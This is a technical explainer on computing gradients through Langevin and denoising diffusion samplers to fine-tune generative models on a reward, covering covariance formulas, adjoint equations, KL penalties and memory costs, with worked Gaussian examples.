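# Differentiating through diffusion sampling to optimise a reward

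## Samplers, rewards and the quantity being optimised

A diffusion model generates an image, a sound or a molecule by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps, using a neural network to estimate each step. Developers train the network on a large collection of examples, so its outputs resemble those examples, including their faults. Many users want something more specific. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives examples from several fields: users of an image model want pictures that people find more beautiful, and biologists with a model of RNA want sequences that a cell translates efficiently, not just typical ones.

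A reward, R, is a function that gives each finished sample a number, higher for better. It can be a simple measure, such as the average brightness of an image, or a second neural network that predicts human ratings. Optimising a reward through diffusion sampling means changing the model's parameters so that its samples score higher on average. This requires the gradient of the average reward, which is the list of its derivatives with respect to every parameter. The gradient is hard to compute because the parameters affect the finished sample only through a long run of noisy steps.

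Generating many samples and keeping the best avoids the problem. Uehara and colleagues point out that this works well only if the model already produces good samples fairly often. If one sample in ten thousand is good enough, finding each one takes ten thousand runs on average. Finetuning (further training of the pretrained model, here on the reward) is meant to make such samples common.

### Langevin samplers

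A sampler is a procedure that turns random noise into a sample by repeating a parameterised update:

X_{k+1} = f_k(X_k, θ) + noise

Here θ stands for the parameters and k counts the steps. One complete run is called a rollout. The finished sample is a random draw from the outcome distribution, π*(θ), which depends on θ. The framing and notation come from *Implicit Diffusion* (Marion, Korba and colleagues, 2024), which applies them to both Langevin dynamics and denoising diffusion.

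Langevin dynamics needs a potential V(x, θ), a function that is low where samples should be common and high where they should be rare. Each step moves a little way downhill and adds Gaussian noise:

X_{k+1} = X_k − γ ∇V(X_k, θ) + √(2γ) ξ_k

∇V is the gradient with respect to x, γ is the step size and ξ_k is a fresh standard Gaussian draw. The noise keeps the state from settling permanently in a nearby minimum of V. For small steps, the state's distribution converges to the density exp(−V(x, θ))/Z(θ) from any starting point, where Z(θ), the integral of exp(−V) over all x, normalises the density.

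For a simple one-dimensional test case, let V(x, θ) = (x − θ)²/2. The sampler then converges to a Gaussian with mean θ and variance close to 1. The finite step size γ raises the variance slightly, to 1/(1 − γ/2), which is about 1.05 at γ = 0.1.

Langevin dynamics on its own generates images poorly, and Zheng and Lan (2026) give two reasons in *Rethinking the Diffusion Model from a Langevin Perspective*. A network that has learned the downhill direction from data is reliable only near real data, but generation has to start far from it. The sampler also moves slowly between separate clusters of plausible samples. Diffusion models get round these problems by learning a different direction for each noise level.

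### Denoising diffusion and flow models

The network in a diffusion model learns the score, which is the gradient of the log density of noisy data with respect to the sample. For the density exp(−V)/Z, the score is −∇V. To train the network, developers add a known amount of noise to a real image and have the network predict that noise. The predicted noise is the score multiplied by a negative factor that depends on the noise level.

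Sampling starts from pure Gaussian noise at t = 0 and ends with a finished sample at t = T. In one standard version it follows a stochastic differential equation (SDE):

dX_t = [X_t + 2 s_θ(X_t, t)] dt + √2 dB_t

The network s_θ(x, t) estimates the score at time t, and dB_t is the continuous-time form of adding a little independent Gaussian noise at each step. There is also a deterministic version, an ordinary differential equation (ODE), with no added noise and half the score term:

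dX_t = [X_t + s_θ(X_t, t)] dt

The ODE sampler's only randomness is in its starting point. Given an exact score and the right starting noise, the SDE and the ODE have the same distribution at every time t. Their distributions over whole paths generally differ, as *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models* (2026) notes. Practitioners mostly use ODE samplers, which often need far fewer steps than SDE samplers, according to *Minimax Optimality of the Probability Flow ODE for Diffusion Models* (2025).

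Flow matching reaches a similar sampler by another road. Developers pair a noise draw X_0 with a data point X_1, form the mixture (1 − t)X_0 + tX_1, and train a network v_θ(x, t) to predict its velocity, X_1 − X_0. The sampler then follows dX_t = v_θ(X_t, t) dt from t = 0 to t = 1. The difference from diffusion is smaller than it looks. Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024), in *Adjoint Matching*, write both kinds of model in one form, because velocity and score determine each other. For the straight-line mixture the relation is

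v(x, t) = x/t + ((1 − t)/t) s(x, t)

The same form lets us turn any of these ODEs into an SDE with the same distribution at each time, by adding noise of size σ(t) and adding σ(t)²/2 times the score to the drift. The diffusion SDE above is the case σ = √2. So a finetuning method for one family generally carries over to the other, and we can choose the amount of noise during finetuning freely, though the choice matters a good deal.

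The more fundamental difference, which determines the available gradient formulas, is between Langevin samplers and denoising chains, including flow models. A Langevin sampler can run indefinitely, and the distribution of its samples eventually stops depending on the starting point, whereas a denoising chain has a fixed number of steps, each of which performs a different update.

### The objective

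Marion and colleagues state the general problem as

minimise ℓ(θ) = F(π*(θ))

where F takes a whole distribution and returns one number. Three choices of F cover most uses. The simplest is the negative expected reward, −E[R(X)] for X drawn from π*(θ), so that minimising ℓ maximises the average reward.

Another choice is a distance to a reference distribution p_ref from which samples are available. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

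KL(p‖q) = E[log p(x) − log q(x)], with x drawn from p

The KL divergence KL(p‖q) is zero when p and q are the same distribution and positive otherwise. Setting F(p) = KL(p_ref‖p) trains the sampler to imitate p_ref. For Langevin samplers, this is the classical way to fit an energy-based model, which is a model defined by its potential.

The remaining choice, and the usual one in finetuning, is a weighted sum. In their image experiments, Marion and colleagues minimise −λE[R(X)] + β KL(π*(θ)‖π*(θ₀)), where θ₀ are the pretrained weights, so the sampler π*(θ₀) is the base model. The finetuned model now comes first in the divergence, and the order matters. Suppose the base model produces two separate kinds of image, half the time each, and finetuning removes one kind while leaving the other as it was. The divergence is log 2, about 0.69, with the finetuned model first, but it would be infinite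 with the base model first. The usual penalty for losing half of what the model could produce is therefore finite and modest.

Without a penalty, and with a flexible enough sampler, the best distribution would put all its probability on the highest-scoring samples, however odd they looked. *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models* (2025) describes the aim as to "improve" the reward rather than "maximize" it, because a sampler that moves too far from the original model over-optimises the reward and loses quality.

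With the penalty, the optimum has an exact form. Among all distributions p, the one that maximises E[R(X)] − β KL(p‖p_base) is

p(x) ∝ p_base(x) exp(R(x)/β)

This is the tilted distribution, which multiplies the base model's probability for each sample by a factor that grows with the sample's reward. If the base model produces two images equally often and their rewards differ by 1, the one with the higher reward becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other at β = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely at β = 0.1. An image that the base model can never produce stays impossible, whatever its reward. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues point out that finetuning language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback has the same target.

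The formula describes the optimum over all distributions, but a network can reach only those that some θ produces. Most methods compute the KL penalty over whole rollouts rather than just finished samples, and in that case even a very flexible network may not reach the optimum.

### Why ordinary differentiation is not enough

In general, π*(θ) has no convenient formula, so one can't simply write down the average reward and differentiate it. The Langevin density is explicit except for Z(θ), which depends on θ and is an integral over every possible image. For a noisy denoising chain, the density of a finished sample is an integral over all the paths that could have led to it.

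Differentiating only the last update is not enough, because θ enters at every step and each state depends on the one before. For example, each step of the one-dimensional Langevin sampler multiplies the previous state by 1 − γ and adds γθ plus noise, so after k steps the derivative of the sample with respect to θ is 1 − (1 − γ)^k. The correct long-run value is 1, because the distribution shifts by the same amount as θ. At γ = 0.1, differentiating through only the last step gives 0.1, while differentiating through ten steps gives 0.65 and through fifty gives 0.995.

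Automatic differentiation can apply the chain rule through all the sampling steps, but it has to store or recompute the network's activations at each one. Langevin samplers make this avoidable because the gradient of their average reward equals a covariance that can be estimated from samples alone. Training is slow if every parameter update has to wait for a full rollout, so single-loop methods alternate one sampling step with one parameter update.

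### Pathwise and score-function gradients

Nearly all the estimators in this field come from two older ideas, which *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) surveys in detail.

A pathwise gradient estimator expresses the sample as a deterministic function of the parameters θ and some noise ε, X = g(ε, θ). It differentiates the reward R(g(ε, θ)) with respect to θ while holding ε fixed, then averages over draws of ε. Both the reward and the sampler must be differentiable.

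A score-function gradient does not require differentiating the reward. It averages R(X) ∇_θ log p_θ(X), where p_θ is the density of X, so the reward weights the change in θ that would make each sample more likely. The reward can be anything that returns a number, including a physical simulator or a human rating. "Score" here means the derivative of the log-density with respect to θ, whereas a diffusion model's score is the derivative with respect to the sample. The method also needs a probability to differentiate. A noisy denoising chain has one at every step because each step is a Gaussian draw, but a deterministic ODE sampler has no such step probabilities.

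Both estimators are correct on average under mild conditions, but their variances can differ greatly. Suppose X = θ + ε, where ε is standard Gaussian, the reward is −(x − c)², and θ is 3 away from c. The true gradient has magnitude 6. A single-sample pathwise estimate has variance 4, while a single-sample score-function estimate has variance 222. Subtracting the average reward before weighting, a standard remedy, reduces the score-function variance to 82. However, Mohamed and colleagues show that the order can reverse for sharply peaked functions.

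*Reward Score Matching* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) shows that many current finetuning methods, despite quite different derivations, amount to regressing the network's score on the base model's score plus a correction towards higher reward. They differ mainly in how they estimate the correction, with the same split between methods that use the reward's gradients and methods that use only its values.

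### Changing the weights, the update or the noise

Finetuning is one of three ways to get higher-reward samples out of a pretrained model by optimisation, and the other two keep θ fixed. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) writes the whole sampler as a map M_θ(z) from noise z to a finished sample. Finetuning adjusts θ to maximise the average of R(M_θ(z)) over random z. Noise optimisation adjusts z to maximise R(M_θ(z)) for one sample at a time.

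Guidance adds a push towards higher reward to each sampling update. This is simple for a Langevin sampler, because replacing V with V − R/β makes it settle at exactly the tilted distribution. Denoising chains are harder to guide because the reward applies to finished samples while the push has to act on partly noisy ones, so guidance methods have to estimate the reward a noisy state will eventually lead to.

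Exact tilting is not always desirable. Marion and colleagues compared a Langevin sampler guided by a smoothed version of their reward with one whose parameters they had trained. They found that guidance tended to overfit the reward because it moved outside the family of distributions that the parameters could express. They also favour finetuning because the developer can hand over new weights that work with any standard sampler, so downstream users need neither the reward nor a modified sampling procedure.

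Tang and colleagues argue the opposite. Finetuning must be repeated for every new reward, and it usually relies on a limited set of prompts, so it may not generalise to others. Noise optimisation needs no training and works on whatever prompt is given. However, it requires more computation at generation time, because each new sample needs its own optimisation, usually with gradients back through the whole sampler.

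Recent work has reduced that computation. In *Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat the network's predictions along the rollout as free variables, alongside the initial noise, so no gradient has to pass through the network. They report a tenfold speed-up over Tang and colleagues' method. Their results on 400 prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older open image model, also show how to interpret a reward score. They optimised HPSv2, a model of human preferences, and separately measured VQAScore, which rates how well an image matches its prompt and was not used in the optimisation.

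| Method | HPSv2 (optimised) | VQAScore (not optimised) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 23.5 | 70.4 |
| Best of ten samples | 27.5 | 76.9 |
| Noise optimisation | 33.7 | 76.7 |
| Trajectory optimisation | 40.8 | 79.2 |

Noise optimisation raised HPSv2, the score it optimised, by more than twice as much as picking the best of ten samples did, but it did no better on VQAScore, the independent measure. Trajectory optimisation beat best-of-ten on both, by 13 points on HPSv2 but only about 2 on VQAScore. Much of an optimiser's gain is specific to the scorer it optimises, and changing θ instead of z does nothing by itself to remove that problem.

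## Gradients of a Langevin sampler run to equilibrium

Once a Langevin sampler has run to equilibrium, its samples have the explicit density p_θ(x) = exp(−V(x, θ))/Z(θ), so we can differentiate this formula instead of the rollout.

### The reward gradient as a covariance

The obstacle is Z(θ), which nobody can compute for a realistic model. Fortunately the derivative of its logarithm is an average over samples:

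∇θ log Z(θ) = −(1/Z(θ)) ∫ ∇θV(x, θ) exp(−V(x, θ)) dx = −E[∇θV(X, θ)]

Since log p_θ = −V − log Z, it follows that

∇θ log p_θ(x) = E[∇θV(X, θ)] − ∇θV(x, θ)

The loss is ℓ(θ) = −E[R(X)], the integral of −R(x) p_θ(x). Moving the derivative inside the integral, and writing ∇θp_θ as p_θ ∇θ log p_θ, gives

∇ℓ(θ) = E[R(X) ∇θV(X, θ)] − E[R(X)] E[∇θV(X, θ)] = Cov[R(X), ∇θV(X, θ)]

Marion and colleagues train Langevin samplers with this formula. Estimating the gradient involves running a batch of independent chains, computing R and ∇θV for each final sample, and taking the covariance across the batch. This does not require computing Z(θ) or storing the chains' earlier states. A gradient descent step then lowers the potential, relative to its average, where the reward is above average. Subtracting the mean reward reduces the variance of score-function gradients, and the covariance already does this,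 so adding a constant to every reward has no effect. The remaining variance can still be a problem when there are many parameters.

The formula uses only values of R, so the reward need not be differentiable. In one of Marion and colleagues' experiments, the reward is exp(−‖x − μ‖²) on one side of a line and zero on the other. A pathwise gradient would be wrong here, because the derivative of R omits the jump in reward at the line. Their potential describes a mixture of six Gaussians at the corners of a hexagon, and θ sets only the weights. A descent step raises θ_j in proportion to Cov[R(X), r_j(X)], where r_j(x) is the probability that a sample at x came from Gaussian j. A Gaussian therefore gains weight when its samples score better than average.

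*Goal-oriented learning of stochastic differential equations using error bounds on path-space observables* (2026) gives a standard sufficient condition for moving the derivative inside the integral: a single integrable function bounds the θ-derivative of the integrand for all nearby θ. The paper also covers the case where the averaged function itself depends on θ, which adds the average of that function's θ-derivative to the gradient.

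### Fitting data and staying close to a base model

When the aim is to imitate a reference distribution p_ref, the divergence to minimise is

KL(p_ref‖p_θ) = constant + E_ref[V(X, θ)] + log Z(θ)

The derivative of log Z is the one above, so the gradient is

E_data[∇θV(X, θ)] − E_model[∇θV(X, θ)]

where the first average is over the data and the second is over the sampler's own output. This is how developers train energy-based models, in which V is the energy. Each step lowers the energy at the data points and raises it at the model's samples, and the two effects cancel when the averages agree. The data average is cheap. The model average is the expensive part, because it calls for Langevin samples at the current θ, and most practical schemes update θ before the chains have reached equilibrium.

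Marion and colleagues used the rule to train a small energy-based model from scratch. They added a seventh Gaussian at the centre of the hexagon and started with nearly all the weight on it. In the target, three of the outer Gaussians each had about 26% of the weight, and the other four each had about 6%. After 40,000 steps with batches of 1,000 samples, the model had learned the target distribution.

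Finetuning normally uses the other order of the divergence, with the finetuned model first. For a base model that is itself a Langevin sampler with parameters θ₀, the loss −λE[R] + β KL(π*(θ)‖π*(θ₀)) has the gradient

Cov[λR(X) + β(V(X, θ) − V(X, θ₀)), ∇θV(X, θ)]

This is the reward formula with an extra term in the reward. The term's own dependence on θ contributes nothing, because ∇θ log p_θ averages to zero. The order of the two models in the penalty is easy to mix up. In their finetuning update for Langevin samplers, Marion and colleagues write the penalty with the finetuned model first, but use the data-fitting gradient, which belongs to the opposite order.

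### A Gaussian example in full

Take V(x, θ) = (x − θ)²/2 and R(x) = −(x − a)². The equilibrium distribution is Gaussian with mean θ and variance 1, so the loss is

ℓ(θ) = E[(X − a)²] = (θ − a)² + 1

and direct differentiation gives 2(θ − a).

For the covariance formula, write X = θ + ε with ε standard Gaussian. Then ∇θV = −(X − θ) = −ε, and

R(X) = −(θ − a)² − 2(θ − a)ε − ε²

The first term is constant, so its covariance with −ε is 0. The second contributes 2(θ − a) times the variance of ε, which is 1. The third contributes E[ε³], which is 0. The total is 2(θ − a), as expected.

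The pathwise route follows the sampler instead. Let D_k be the derivative of X_k with respect to θ, with the noise held fixed. Differentiating the Langevin step gives

D_{k+1} = (1 − γ)D_k + γ

The derivative D tends to 1, as before, for any step size between 0 and 2. The gradient of the loss is the average of −R′(X)D, which tends to E[2(X − a)] = 2(θ − a).

The two routes agree only for vanishingly small steps. One more step must leave the discrete sampler's long-run variance v unchanged, so v = (1 − γ)²v + 2γ, which gives the value quoted earlier, v = 2/(2 − γ). The covariance formula, applied to these samples, returns 2(θ − a)v. The pathwise calculation still returns 2(θ − a), which is the exact gradient for the discrete sampler, since the step size changes the variance of its samples but not their mean. With θ − a = 3 the values are:

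| Step size γ | Long-run variance | Covariance gradient | Pathwise gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.005 | 6.03 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 1.053 | 6.32 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 1.333 | 8.00 | 6 |
| 1 | 2.000 | 12.00 | 6 |

The covariance formula is off because it assumes the density exp(−V)/Z, and the discrete sampler has a slightly different one. Here the error only lengthens the descent step, and both gradients vanish at θ = a. In a model where θ also changed the spread of the samples, the error would generally shift the optimum too. (Marion and colleagues use the same Gaussian as an illustration, but with a misplaced factor of 2. The update they print would settle at a variance near 1/2.)

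### Pathwise derivatives for other potentials

For a general potential the recursion becomes

D_{k+1} = (I − γ∇²V)D_k − γ∇ₓ∇θV

where ∇²V, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of V with respect to x. In the Gaussian example it equals 1 everywhere, so old contributions fade at a steady rate. On a ridge between two wells it has a negative eigenvalue, and there the derivative grows.

*Computation of sensitivities for the invariant measure of a parameter dependent diffusion* (Assaraf, Jourdain and colleagues, 2015) gives sufficient conditions for the long-run average of these derivatives to exist and to equal the derivative of the long-run average. The potential need not be convex. The main condition compares its most negative curvature with the speed at which the sampler converges, and the double well x⁴ − cx² satisfies it if c is small enough. Deep wells are harder because a change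 in θ may shift probability from one well to the other, and a path with fixed noise reflects that shift only around its rare crossings, when its derivative can become enormous. The covariance formula has no such growing term, but it also needs samples that visit both wells in the right proportions.

Assaraf and colleagues also prove a version of the Green–Kubo formula from statistical physics, which avoids differentiating the path. Let G be the change in the drift per unit change in the parameter. For a sampler started at equilibrium, the derivative of E[R(X)] is

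∫₀^∞ E[R(X_0) (∇V·G − ∇·G)(X_s)] ds

The formula works even if G is not the gradient of any function. It requires an integral over time, which the user has to cut off, and Assaraf and colleagues warn that choosing the cut-off can need care. If the parameter changes only the potential, so that G = −∇ₓ(∂V/∂θ), we can do the integral exactly, and it equals −Cov[R, ∂V/∂θ]. This is the earlier covariance formula, with the sign for the reward instead of the loss.

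### Implicit differentiation over distributions

There is a more general way to differentiate the result of a long iteration without going back through it. Suppose x*(θ) minimises a function g(x, θ) of ordinary vectors. At the minimum the gradient ∇ₓg is zero, and it stays zero as θ changes. Differentiating that condition gives

∇ₓₓg · (dx*/dθ) + ∇ₓθg = 0

which is a linear system for the unknown dx*/dθ. This is the implicit function theorem, and it requires the matrix ∇ₓₓg to be invertible. How the optimiser found the minimum makes no difference. With g = (x − θ)²/2, the equation reads dx*/dθ − 1 = 0.

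Marion and colleagues carry the idea over to samplers by treating sampling as optimisation over distributions. Langevin dynamics steadily reduces G(p, θ) = KL(p‖π*(θ)), where p is the current distribution of the samples, and equilibrium is its minimum. The unknown is now a function u(x), which gives the rate at which the density at x changes with θ. It solves

∫ ∇ₚₚG[x, x′] u(x′) dx′ = −∇ₚθG[x]

and the gradient of the loss is the integral of F′(x)u(x), where F′(x) measures how the objective F responds to a little extra probability at x. For an expected reward, F′(x) = −R(x).

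With a finite number of possible samples, say 1,000, the integrals become sums and the system has 1,000 equations, which a computer can solve. But u has a value for every possible sample, and even if each pixel is either black or white, there are 2^784, or about 10^236, possible images of 28 by 28 pixels. Marion and colleagues conclude that solving the system is generally infeasible.

Plain Langevin dynamics happens to be an exception. For the KL divergence, the equation at x involves u only at x, apart from one constant that keeps the total probability equal to 1. We can solve it by hand:

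u(x) = p_θ(x)(E[∇θV(X, θ)] − ∇θV(x, θ))

Putting this into the integral gives Cov[R, ∇θV] again. So the general theorem adds nothing for samplers that already have an explicit density, and for most others it leads to a system of equations that nobody can solve. For instance, if the samples repel one another, G contains a term for every pair of points, and the equations no longer separate.

### Forward propagation

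Many stochastic processes settle to an equilibrium whose density has no known formula. This is common when the drift isn't the gradient of a potential, or when the noise depends on the state. The textbook approach is to solve one partial differential equation for the density and another for its sensitivity to θ, which requires an extremely large amount of computation in high dimensions. Wang and Sirignano (2023), in *Continuous-time stochastic gradient descent for optimizing over the stationary distribution*, instead compute the pathwise derivative and update θ during the simulation.

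For a process dX_t = μ(X_t, θ) dt + σ dB_t with constant noise, the algorithm carries a sensitivity matrix S_t, the derivative of the state with respect to the parameters, which evolves as

dS_t = (∇ₓμ · S_t + ∇θμ) dt

With μ = −∇ₓV, this is the continuous-time form of the recursion for D_k. To maximise an expected reward, we would update θ along ∇R(X_t)S_t with a slowly decreasing learning rate. This requires the reward to be differentiable, but the density can be unknown.

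Wang and Sirignano treat a different objective: they want the equilibrium average of some function f to match a target b, and minimise (E[f(X)] − b)². The gradient is then a product of two averages, 2(E[f(X)] − b) and the derivative of E[f(X)]. Multiplying two estimates from the same path would give a biased result, because their errors are correlated. The algorithm therefore runs a second copy, X̄_t, with independent noise:

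dθ_t/dt = −2α_t (f(X̄_t) − b) ∇f(X_t) S_t

where α_t is the learning rate, for example C/(1 + t).

One test case shows how much the second copy matters. The process is dX_t = (θ − X_t) dt + dB_t, which has equilibrium mean θ and variance 1/2, and the aim is to choose θ so that E[X²] = 2. The algorithm finds one of the two correct answers, θ = ±√1.5 (about ±1.22), depending on where it starts. With a single copy, the average update would be zero at θ = ±0.71, where E[X²] is only 1.

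They proved that the gradient of the objective tends to zero with probability 1 when the drift is linear in the state and the noise is constant. *A Forward Propagation Algorithm for Online Optimization of Nonlinear Stochastic Differential Equations* (Wang and Sirignano, 2022) proves the same for nonlinear processes that are dissipative, which means roughly that two copies driven by the same noise always move closer together. Langevin dynamics meets this condition when the potential is strongly convex, but not when it has several wells.

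These guarantees are limited, since a point with zero gradient need not be a global minimum and neither theorem gives a rate of convergence. The nonlinear theorem also requires f to have bounded derivatives, which excludes a quadratic reward. Both theorems assume that the drift at x = 0 stays bounded over all θ, which fails even for the drift θ − x unless θ is bounded. The algorithm still works in that example and in several nonlinear ones, including a system of 1,000 interacting particles with one shared parameter.

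### The cost of many parameters

The sensitivity matrix has one row for each coordinate of the state and one column for each parameter. Its size doesn't grow with the length of the simulation, which is an advantage over storing a whole rollout, but it does grow with the size of the network. Marion and colleagues say that forward differentiation of this kind does not scale well to large machine-learning problems, and the sizes in their own image experiment support this. The model they finetuned on small colour images has 53.2 million parameters, and each image has 3,072 values, so the sensitivity matrix would hold about 163 billion numbers for every sample in the batch.

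Wang, Blanchet and Glynn (2024), in *An Efficient High-Dimensional Gradient Estimator for Stochastic Differential Equations*, give an unbiased gradient estimator for which the number of simulated equations doesn't depend on the number of parameters. Changing a drift parameter nudges the state at each moment. Each nudge changes the expected reward by the size of the nudge times the derivative of the expected future reward with respect to the state, and that derivative has only as many components as the state. The estimator picks one random time, computes the nudge at that time, and simulates how the rest of the path responds to small changes in the state. With d state coordinates and n parameters, it simulates d + d² equations if the noise doesn't depend on θ, while ordinary pathwise differentiation simulates d + dn.

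The estimator's test case was a neural network that steers a point mass across a plane, so d = 4. With ten million parameters, the estimator requires 20 equations, compared with 40 million for pathwise differentiation. Its running time barely increased up to about that size, and for the larger networks it was more than ten times faster than pathwise differentiation, with smaller standard errors on average.

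Badolle, Gupta and Khammash (2024) showed in *The generator gradient estimator is an adjoint state method* that the estimator belongs to the adjoint state methods already used for ordinary differential equations, in which the amount of computation depends on the number of state variables and not on the number of parameters. The estimator measures the reward over a run of fixed length, so it does not replace forward propagation at equilibrium.

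## Gradients through a denoising chain of fixed length

A denoising sampler stops after a set number of steps, so it has no equilibrium density to differentiate. If the reward is differentiable, we can still take a pathwise gradient through the whole rollout. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol et al., 2023) did this for Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 50 sampling steps, and called the method Direct Reward Fine-Tuning (DRaFT).

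### The chain rule over the steps

The rollout X_{k+1} = f_k(X_k, θ) + noise now runs from the starting noise X_0 to the finished sample X_N. As before, D_k is the derivative of X_k with respect to θ with the noise held fixed. If J_k is the Jacobian of step k, the matrix of derivatives of f_k with respect to X_k, then

D_{k+1} = ∂f_k/∂θ + J_k D_k, with D_0 = 0

The first term is the direct effect of θ on this step, and the second carries forward its effect on all the earlier ones. Unrolling the recursion gives

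dR/dθ = Σ_k ∇R(X_N)ᵀ J_{N−1} ⋯ J_{k+1} ∂f_k/∂θ

so each step's direct effect reaches the reward through the Jacobians of all the steps after it. For the last step there are no Jacobians left and the product drops out.

The order of multiplication decides whether the calculation is practical. D_k has a column for every parameter, which is the problem that forward propagation ran into. Starting from the reward instead, we only have to carry a vector the size of one sample:

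a_N = ∇R(X_N), a_k = J_kᵀ a_{k+1}, dR/dθ = Σ_k (∂f_k/∂θ)ᵀ a_{k+1}

This is backpropagation. The adjoint state a_k is the derivative of the final reward with respect to X_k. Automatic differentiation computes J_kᵀ a_{k+1} without forming the matrix J_k. Adjoint matching, a later method, uses the adjoint state as a regression target.

Two steps of a flow sampler show how the steps interact. If X_1 = X_0 + h_0 v(X_0) and X_2 = X_1 + h_1 v(X_1), then

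dX_2/dθ = h_0 ∂_θv(X_0) + h_1 ∂_θv(X_1) + h_0 h_1 ∂ₓv(X_1) ∂_θv(X_0)

*LeapAlign* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls the last term the nested gradient. It arises because a change to the first step also changes the input of the second. Expanding the gradient this way for N steps gives 2^N − 1 terms, or about 10^15 for a 50-step sampler, and only 50 of those involve a single step. The backward recursion sums all the terms in 50 steps.

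### Adjoint equations for ODE samplers

Suppose the sampler follows dX_t = μ(t, X_t, θ) dt from t = 0 to t = T. One Euler step of size h has the Jacobian I + h ∂ₓμ, so the backward recursion becomes

a_t = a_{t+h} + h ∂ₓμᵀ a_{t+h}

Letting h go to zero gives the adjoint equations:

da_t/dt = −∂ₓμ(t, X_t, θ)ᵀ a_t, with a_T = ∇R(X_T)

dR/dθ = ∫₀ᵀ ∂_θμ(t, X_t, θ)ᵀ a_t dt

The first equation has its known value at the end, so a solver has to run it backwards. It helps to introduce a reversed clock s = T − t and write Z_s for the state, A_s for the adjoint state and G_s for the part of the gradient accumulated so far:

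dZ_s/ds = −μ(T − s, Z_s, θ), with Z_0 = X_T

dA_s/ds = ∂ₓμ(T − s, Z_s, θ)ᵀ A_s, with A_0 = ∇R(X_T)

dG_s/ds = ∂_θμ(T − s, Z_s, θ)ᵀ A_s, with G_0 = 0

At s = T, G is the full gradient. All three lines evaluate μ or its derivatives at time T − s, but Marion and colleagues print the first line with the unreversed time. Their pseudocode also has an error in the update of G, which multiplies G by the state derivative instead of multiplying A by the parameter derivative. A program that followed it literally would leave G at zero.

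### Adjoint equations for SDE samplers

With noise added, the process becomes dX_t = μ(t, X_t, θ) dt + √2 dB_t. The noise term depends on neither X nor θ, so it disappears when we differentiate with the noise held fixed. The equations for a_t and dR/dθ are therefore the same as before, evaluated along the path the sampler took. Each rollout gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the average reward.

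An ODE solver can retrace its path backwards from X_T alone. An SDE solver also needs the noise, because many different noisy paths end at the same X_T. It can store every draw, or store only the random number generator's seed and regenerate the draws. Marion and colleagues point to the second option.

A noisy sampler also makes it easy to penalise departures from the base model. The path KL, which is the divergence between the whole trajectories of two samplers, is the average of ∫₀ᵀ c dt, where

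c(t, x, θ) = ¼ ‖μ(t, x, θ) − μ(t, x, θ₀)‖²

To include it, Marion and colleagues append the running total of c to the state as one more coordinate, which the reward then takes into account. In the adjoint equations, a penalty of weight β adds β ∂ₓc to the right-hand side of da_t/dt and subtracts β ∂_θc inside the integral for the gradient. (Their formula omits the factor ¼, which has the same effect as making β four times larger.)

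### A Gaussian denoiser in full

Marion and colleagues work through a case in which everything has a formula. The data are Gaussian with mean θ and variance 1. At sampler time t the noisy data have mean θe^{−(T−t)} and variance 1, so the exact score is −(x − θe^{−(T−t)}). Putting this into the diffusion SDE gives

dX_t = [−X_t + 2θe^{−(T−t)}] dt + √2 dB_t

Here ∂ₓμ = −1 and ∂_θμ = 2e^{−(T−t)}. The adjoint equation is da_t/dt = a_t, with solution a_t = R′(X_T)e^{−(T−t)}, and therefore

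dR/dθ = R′(X_T) ∫₀ᵀ 2e^{−2(T−t)} dt = R′(X_T)(1 − e^{−2T})

The factor is slightly less than 1 (0.998 at T = 3) because the sampler starts from mean 0, while the noisy data at t = 0 have mean θe^{−T}.

For the ODE sampler, the state cancels out of the drift, leaving dX_t = θe^{−(T−t)} dt. The adjoint state therefore stays at R′(X_T), and the factor is 1 − e^{−T}, or 0.950 at T = 3. The error in the ODE's starting mean persists to the end, while the SDE's pull towards the correct mean removes most of it. This pull also makes the SDE's adjoint state shrink backwards in time, so the last third of the run contributes 87% of the gradient, compared with 67% for the ODE.

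In this example, if a program mistakenly evaluated ∂_θμ at time s instead of T − s, the SDE calculation would return R′(X_T) · 2Te^{−T}, which at T = 3 is less than a third of the correct value.

### Memory, and what it costs to save it

The backward pass needs the Jacobian at every state that the sampler visited. The states themselves take little memory. Stable Diffusion represents a 512 by 512 pixel image as a latent, a compressed version made of 16,384 numbers, so 50 latents fit in about 3 MB. The memory problem comes from each step's activations, the intermediate values in every layer of the network.

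Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, estimate that differentiating through the full Stable Diffusion chain would need about 1 TB of GPU memory for a single image. They multiply the 20 GB that ordinary training takes by fifty, which counts the weights and the optimiser's statistics fifty times, so the estimate is probably too high. But fifty sets of activations would still be far too much for one GPU. Video needs even more memory. In *Diffusion-DRF* (2026), peak memory is 56 GB with one differentiated step and grows by about 6 GB with each additional step.

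Gradient checkpointing removes most of the memory problem. Clark and colleagues store only the latent that enters each step and recompute the activations one step at a time during the backward pass. This gives the same gradient but requires one extra forward pass per step. If a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, a 50-step update takes the equivalent of 200 forward passes, compared with 150 without checkpointing and 50 for generating the image alone. Prabhudesai and colleagues report a higher overhead for their own version, at double the processing per training step.

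Low-rank adapters (LoRA) save memory by training far fewer parameters. A layer that computed Wx now computes Wx + BAx, where W is frozen and A and B are thin trainable matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, adapters of rank 8 have 16,000 trainable numbers instead of a million. Prabhudesai and colleagues used LoRA to cut the trained parameters from 800 million to 800,000. By their figures, this halved memory use to about 500 GB, and checkpointing then reduced it to 15 GB. With LoRA, however, finetuning can make only low-rank changes to each layer. Clark and colleagues used rank 8 for small sets of prompts and 32 for large ones.

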